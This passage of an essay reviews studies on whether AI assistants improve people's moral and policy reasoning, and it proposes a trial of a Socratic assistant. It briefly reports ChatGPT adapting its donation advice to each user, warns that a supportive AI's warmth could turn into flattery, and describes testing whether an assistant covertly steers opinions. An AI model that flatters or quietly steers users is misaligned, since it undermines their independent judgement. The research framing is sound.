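Examining the reasoning itself makes more sense. Someone who has learned from an assistant should get the relevant facts right, use each word in the same sense throughout, notice when a conclusion doesn't follow, and answer the best objection to their own view. They should be able to do this without help on an unfamiliar question, preferably weeks later. No single study seems to have measured all of this, but several have measured parts of it.

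### Seven minutes with a reflection partner

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and MIT, published a trial that measured how well people argued with each other after talking to an AI. They had 1,173 Americans discuss a policy in 391 groups of three. The policy was ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work or study to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Everyone read a short neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy. They then spent seven minutes on one of three activities before discussing it by text for ten minutes:

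- In 128 groups, each person talked to an AI partner about their view.
- In 132 groups, each person wrote about their view alone. The instructions asked what they thought and why, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason.
- In 131 groups, each person watched an unrelated video.

The AI partner was a version of Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Its instructions covered the same three topics as the writing exercise and told it not to persuade, teach or interview anyone. It could ask for the main reason behind a view, but then had to stop asking "why". It could raise an opposing consideration, but not a series of objections, which might make people defensive. It also had to avoid praising or criticising a view, or hinting that a more moderate one would be better. Its replies had to be two or three sentences long, and it could ask a question only if the answer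 would deepen the person's thinking.

One participant told the partner that people who want help from the government should be happy to contribute to society. It asked how the Medicaid requirement would work in practice, and the participant admitted they had no idea. Later, in the group discussion, the participant distinguished the principle, which they still thought was sound, from the problems of applying it to people too ill to work.

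Li and colleagues scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed for parliamentary debates. It has seven parts, including how fully speakers justify their claims, how they treat counterarguments and whether they look for common ground. The table shows the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | All groups | Groups with opposing views | One-sided groups |
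|---|---|---|---|
| AI partner against video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| AI partner against writing | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Writing against video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

The improvement was modest. About 62% of the groups that had talked to the AI scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if the conversations had made no difference. Writing about the same three topics for the same seven minutes had no detectable effect, so time to think about the policy can't explain the gain.

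The AI partner clearly helped only in the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start. The other 88 groups were so few that the true effect in them could plausibly have been just as large.

### How far to trust the scores

The Gemma model that talked to participants also scored the discussions. It had no information about how each group had prepared, but it might have given higher scores to the kind of argument that another copy of itself had encouraged. Li and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3.1 Pro score all 10,486 messages again, and the two models' scores for the groups were closely correlated (0.88). Gemini also comes from Google, so it may share some of Gemma's biases.

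Three people also scored each message in a sample of 108. Their total scores correlated at 0.70 with Gemma's on messages that both they and Gemma rated as relevant. Agreement was good on how well speakers justified their claims (0.74) and weaker on how they treated counterarguments (0.49), but there was almost no agreement on respect for the groups affected by a policy (0.05). The sample was far too small to show whether people would also have rated the discussions after the AI conversations as better.

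The AI in the trial probably did not pull people strongly towards one side. During the seven minutes, 30% of those who talked to the AI changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of the writers and 17% of the video group. But by the end of the discussion, opinions had moved about equally far, and in the same direction, in all three groups. There was also no sign that the AI's questions pushed people away from whatever they already thought. That would have made their opinions more moderate, but people who had talked to the AI were no more moderate than those who had watched the video.

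The results also show why people's confidence in their own understanding is a poor measure. The writers were less confident than the video group that they understood the policy, mainly because many of them had noticed gaps in their knowledge. About 42% of the writers admitted a gap, compared with 22% of those who talked to the AI. Admitting a gap did not make people argue significantly better or worse overall.

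It is uncertain how much of this applies to Dana. Participants discussed public policies, not decisions about their own bodies, and Li and colleagues measured the quality of a conversation only minutes later. If the benefit depends on disagreement, Dana might gain most by talking to the assistant before she argues with her brother. Participants in the AI condition were also more likely to look things up during the study, so some of the improvement may have come from facts they found themselves.

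### A classroom assistant that would not decide

Gousopoulos (2026), in *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, tested how students reasoned without the AI assistant. The 270 secondary school students, whose average age was between 14 and 15, considered how a community should respond to climate change. One group investigated the question with a chatbot that asked for evidence, raised the interests of people they had forgotten and offered counterarguments, but did not make the decision for them. A second group did the same investigation with printed questions and a teacher's help. A third had ordinary lessons on the subject.

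Every student filled in a worksheet alone before and afterwards. Researchers scored each of seven decision-making steps from 1 to 4, for a total of 7 to 28.

| Group (90 students each) | Before | After | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation with the chatbot | 12.3 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Investigation without it | 12.7 | 17.3 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary lessons | 12.3 | 14.9 | 2.6 |

The chatbot's advantage over the printed questions was 0.69 standard deviations. It was greatest in planning how to carry out a decision and check whether it was working, and smallest in comparing the options. The investigation seems to have contributed more to students' gains than the chatbot did, since students who investigated without the chatbot also gained much more than those who had ordinary lessons.

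Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to each method, so a good teacher or a keen class could account for some of the difference. None of the 1,890 scores for individual steps fell, which is surprising because bad days and marking errors would normally produce a few declines. Students who more often checked the chatbot's claims improved more, but they may have been more diligent to begin with. The worksheets followed soon after the lessons, so the study can't show whether the improvement lasted.

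### An AI teammate in a moral discussion

In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues had 217 university students discuss whether a driverless car should protect its passenger, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally. The students talked in groups of three for ten minutes. Some groups were all human. In others, the third member was GPT-5, which posed as a student and either encouraged agreement or questioned what the others said. Only about a quarter of the students with an AI teammate detected it.

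Trained coders counted how many of each student's claims came with a reason or a qualification. The share was 86% with the supportive AI, 77% with the contrarian one and 76% in the all-human groups. Only the supportive AI made a significant difference, and the evidence for that difference is fairly weak. Students with an AI teammate also had one fewer human to talk to, which may have affected how they argued.

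About a fifth of the students changed their choice after the discussion, and neither AI had a clear effect on whether they did. Jin and colleagues also found no clear effect on the complexity of the justifications students wrote alone afterwards. The supportive AI may therefore have improved the conversation without improving students' reasoning outside it. Its success also poses a problem for designers, because the warmth that encouraged students to explain themselves could easily become flattery.

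### From better judgement to better conduct

Dana could reason perfectly, conclude that she ought to visit her lonely uncle, and still not go. Lara and Deckers accept that their assistant can't directly remove the strong emotions or weakness of will that stop people from acting on their judgement.

Lara and Deckers reply that an AI might help indirectly. People sometimes change their values after hearing a good argument, and their feelings may follow. Virtual reality could make the effects of an action on distant people more vivid. Users might also take more pride in a decision they made themselves. Lara and Deckers even suggest that reasoning with a computer could influence someone's behaviour more than any advice from other people.

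The lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues is relevant to that suggestion because participants' choices could cost them money. Before dividing the £97 prize, each participant talked to ChatGPT, another participant or nobody.

| Advice | Average donation |
|---|---|
| From ChatGPT | £25.80 |
| From another participant | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

None of the differences was significant. People thought much more highly of ChatGPT's advice, but there was no sign that it made them more generous. However, the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that talking to ChatGPT could have done anything from lowering the average donation by £10 to raising it by £1.

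The lack of difference may be partly because the advisers gave similar advice. When they named a sum, ChatGPT suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisers suggested £35.90. Yet when the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how it would divide the prize, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. It seems to have adapted its advice to the person it was talking to.

The result counts against the idea that a chatbot's advice improves behaviour just because people trust it. It is much weaker evidence against Lara and Deckers's proposal, an assistant that would question people's reasons instead of suggesting a sum. The size of a donation also can't show whether people acted on their better judgement, because someone might think carefully and decide to pay off a debt first.

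*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) found that charity appeals written by GPT-4.5 attracted slightly larger donations than appeals written by people, although participants had only ten cents to share out.

The best evidence that moral argument can change everyday conduct comes from philosophy classes. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2019) noted in *Ethics Classes Can Influence Student Behavior* that earlier research suggested such arguments might have little influence on what people do. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), they assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article and joined a 50-minute discussion, and some also watched a video.

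The researchers then checked receipts from campus restaurants. According to UC Riverside (2020), where the study took place, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat ethics, and stayed at 52% among the others. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat ethics agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* reports a similar result from a later study of 730 students.

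In that later study, everyone read an argument for vegetarianism, so the teaching favoured one conclusion. A Socratic assistant shouldn't move everyone in the same direction. If it led some users to give more and others to give less, the average could stay the same even if they had all started to act on better-considered judgements. A fair test of the motivation objection would therefore compare what each person does with what that person thinks they ought to do.

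### When the help stops

A separate question is whether people keep a skill once the assistant is gone. The evidence on this comes from subjects such as mathematics. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems. Some participants could consult GPT-5, which had the solutions, until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems.

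In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the three later problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more of them. But the researchers had excluded people who solved very few of the earlier problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. A second experiment, with 585 people, tested participants beforehand to avoid this flaw. The gap in problems solved was smaller, at 71% against 77%, but still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was not significant.

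How people had used the AI seemed to matter. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. All of these groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand. However, the AI users chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have been more interested in learning.

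A school trial that assigned students to different kinds of help gives better evidence. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports the results.

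| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Guidance prevented the harm, but it didn't leave students better at mathematics than their classmates without AI. Their high practice scores would have been a misleading measure of what they had learned. A moral assistant could mislead researchers in the same way if they judged Dana's reasoning only while she was using it.

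Other studies are less controlled or don't establish long-term effects. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares students' work before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, students finished word problems faster when unsupervised but did worse on such problems in supervised tests. *StudentBench* (2026) found that students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, improved as much after an hour with an AI tutor as after an hour with a human one. They took the final test straight after the lesson, so the gains may not have lasted.

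Socratic questioning may also change how people use AI later. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) compares programming students who had a Socratic tutor with others whose tutor helped them improve their requests to a chatbot. The two groups used AI in similar ways during the tutoring. But in a later project with an unrestricted chatbot, the Socratic group more often asked questions to understand the problem, while the other group more often asked the chatbot to fix errors.

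Questioning also tries people's patience. In a British classroom trial of LearnLM, Google's AI model for teaching, human tutors checked its messages before students saw them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that all five tutors interviewed mentioned and praised its Socratic style, but that tutors often had to step in because it kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. A moral assistant would have the same problem, without a tutor to step in.

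All these subjects have correct answers, which moral questions often lack. The studies suggest that an assistant that gives verdicts might cause the deskilling Vallor feared, while one that guides users might avoid it. Nobody has shown either effect for moral reasoning.

### A trial of a moral assistant

Researchers could test a Socratic assistant with methods these studies have already used. They would randomly assign people to one of five groups, each with four half-hour sessions over a month.

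| Group | What people do in each session | What the Socratic group's results would show by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic assistant | Discuss a dilemma with an AI that questions them and gives no verdict | Not applicable |
| Ordinary chatbot | Discuss it with the same model under its usual instructions | Whether questioning works better than advice |
| Worksheet | Answer printed versions of the assistant's main questions | Whether conversation adds anything |
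| Human partner | Discuss it with a trained person who follows the Socratic instructions | Whether the AI does as well as a person |
| Unrelated activity | Learn about something else | Whether the sessions help at all |

The trial would need roughly 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, which is about the size that Li and colleagues found. If a fifth dropped out, it would have to start with about 220 per group, or 1,100 in all. The human partners would be expensive, so a smaller trial could leave them out.

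**Unaided follow-up.** Everyone would write about new dilemmas before the first session, a day after the last one and three months later, under supervision so that nobody could consult a chatbot. The dilemmas should differ in subject from those in the sessions. If Dana had practised on her kidney question, she might write about whether to report a friend who was cheating an employer. Neither the assistant nor the people who wrote its instructions should see the test questions beforehand.

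Two people would score each answer without knowing who wrote it, which group the writer was in or when they wrote it. They would give separate marks for factual accuracy, clear terms, logic, relevant considerations and replies to objections. A word limit would stop participants from gaining marks by writing more. The scorers would first practise on equally good answers that reached opposite conclusions, and the researchers would replace any scorer who consistently preferred one side. A language model could score the answers as an extra check, but it should come from a different company than the assistant's model.

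To test whether the assistant steers people, the researchers would build it on two models, chosen because they take opposite sides on some of the practice dilemmas when forced to choose. Half the Socratic group would use each model. If people's conclusions on those dilemmas drifted towards the side their model favoured, the assistant would be steering them, even if its questions sounded neutral. The worksheet group would serve as a baseline for both halves, showing how much opinions shift when people think without an AI. With fewer than 90 people per model, the test would detect only fairly strong steering on any one dilemma, so the researchers should combine the results from several.

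People may also be guarded if they think somebody is listening. To address this, Teng and colleagues used a private room and an experimenter who told participants that he or she could not understand Chinese. They also gave participants a fixed three-day period for the follow-up and sent a reminder, which helped keep the delay the same for everyone.

To test conduct, researchers could tell everyone at the three-month session that they would receive an extra £20 the following week, and ask how much of it they thought they ought to give away. When the money arrived, each person would choose in private what to do with it, using a code number instead of a name. The difference between what people said they ought to give and what they gave would show how far they acted on their own judgement. The researchers should report both amounts, because someone who decided they ought to give nothing, and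 gave nothing, would show no difference.

Researchers should also state in advance that their main comparison will be between the Socratic assistant and the worksheet after three months, because printed questions cost almost nothing and can't flatter anyone.
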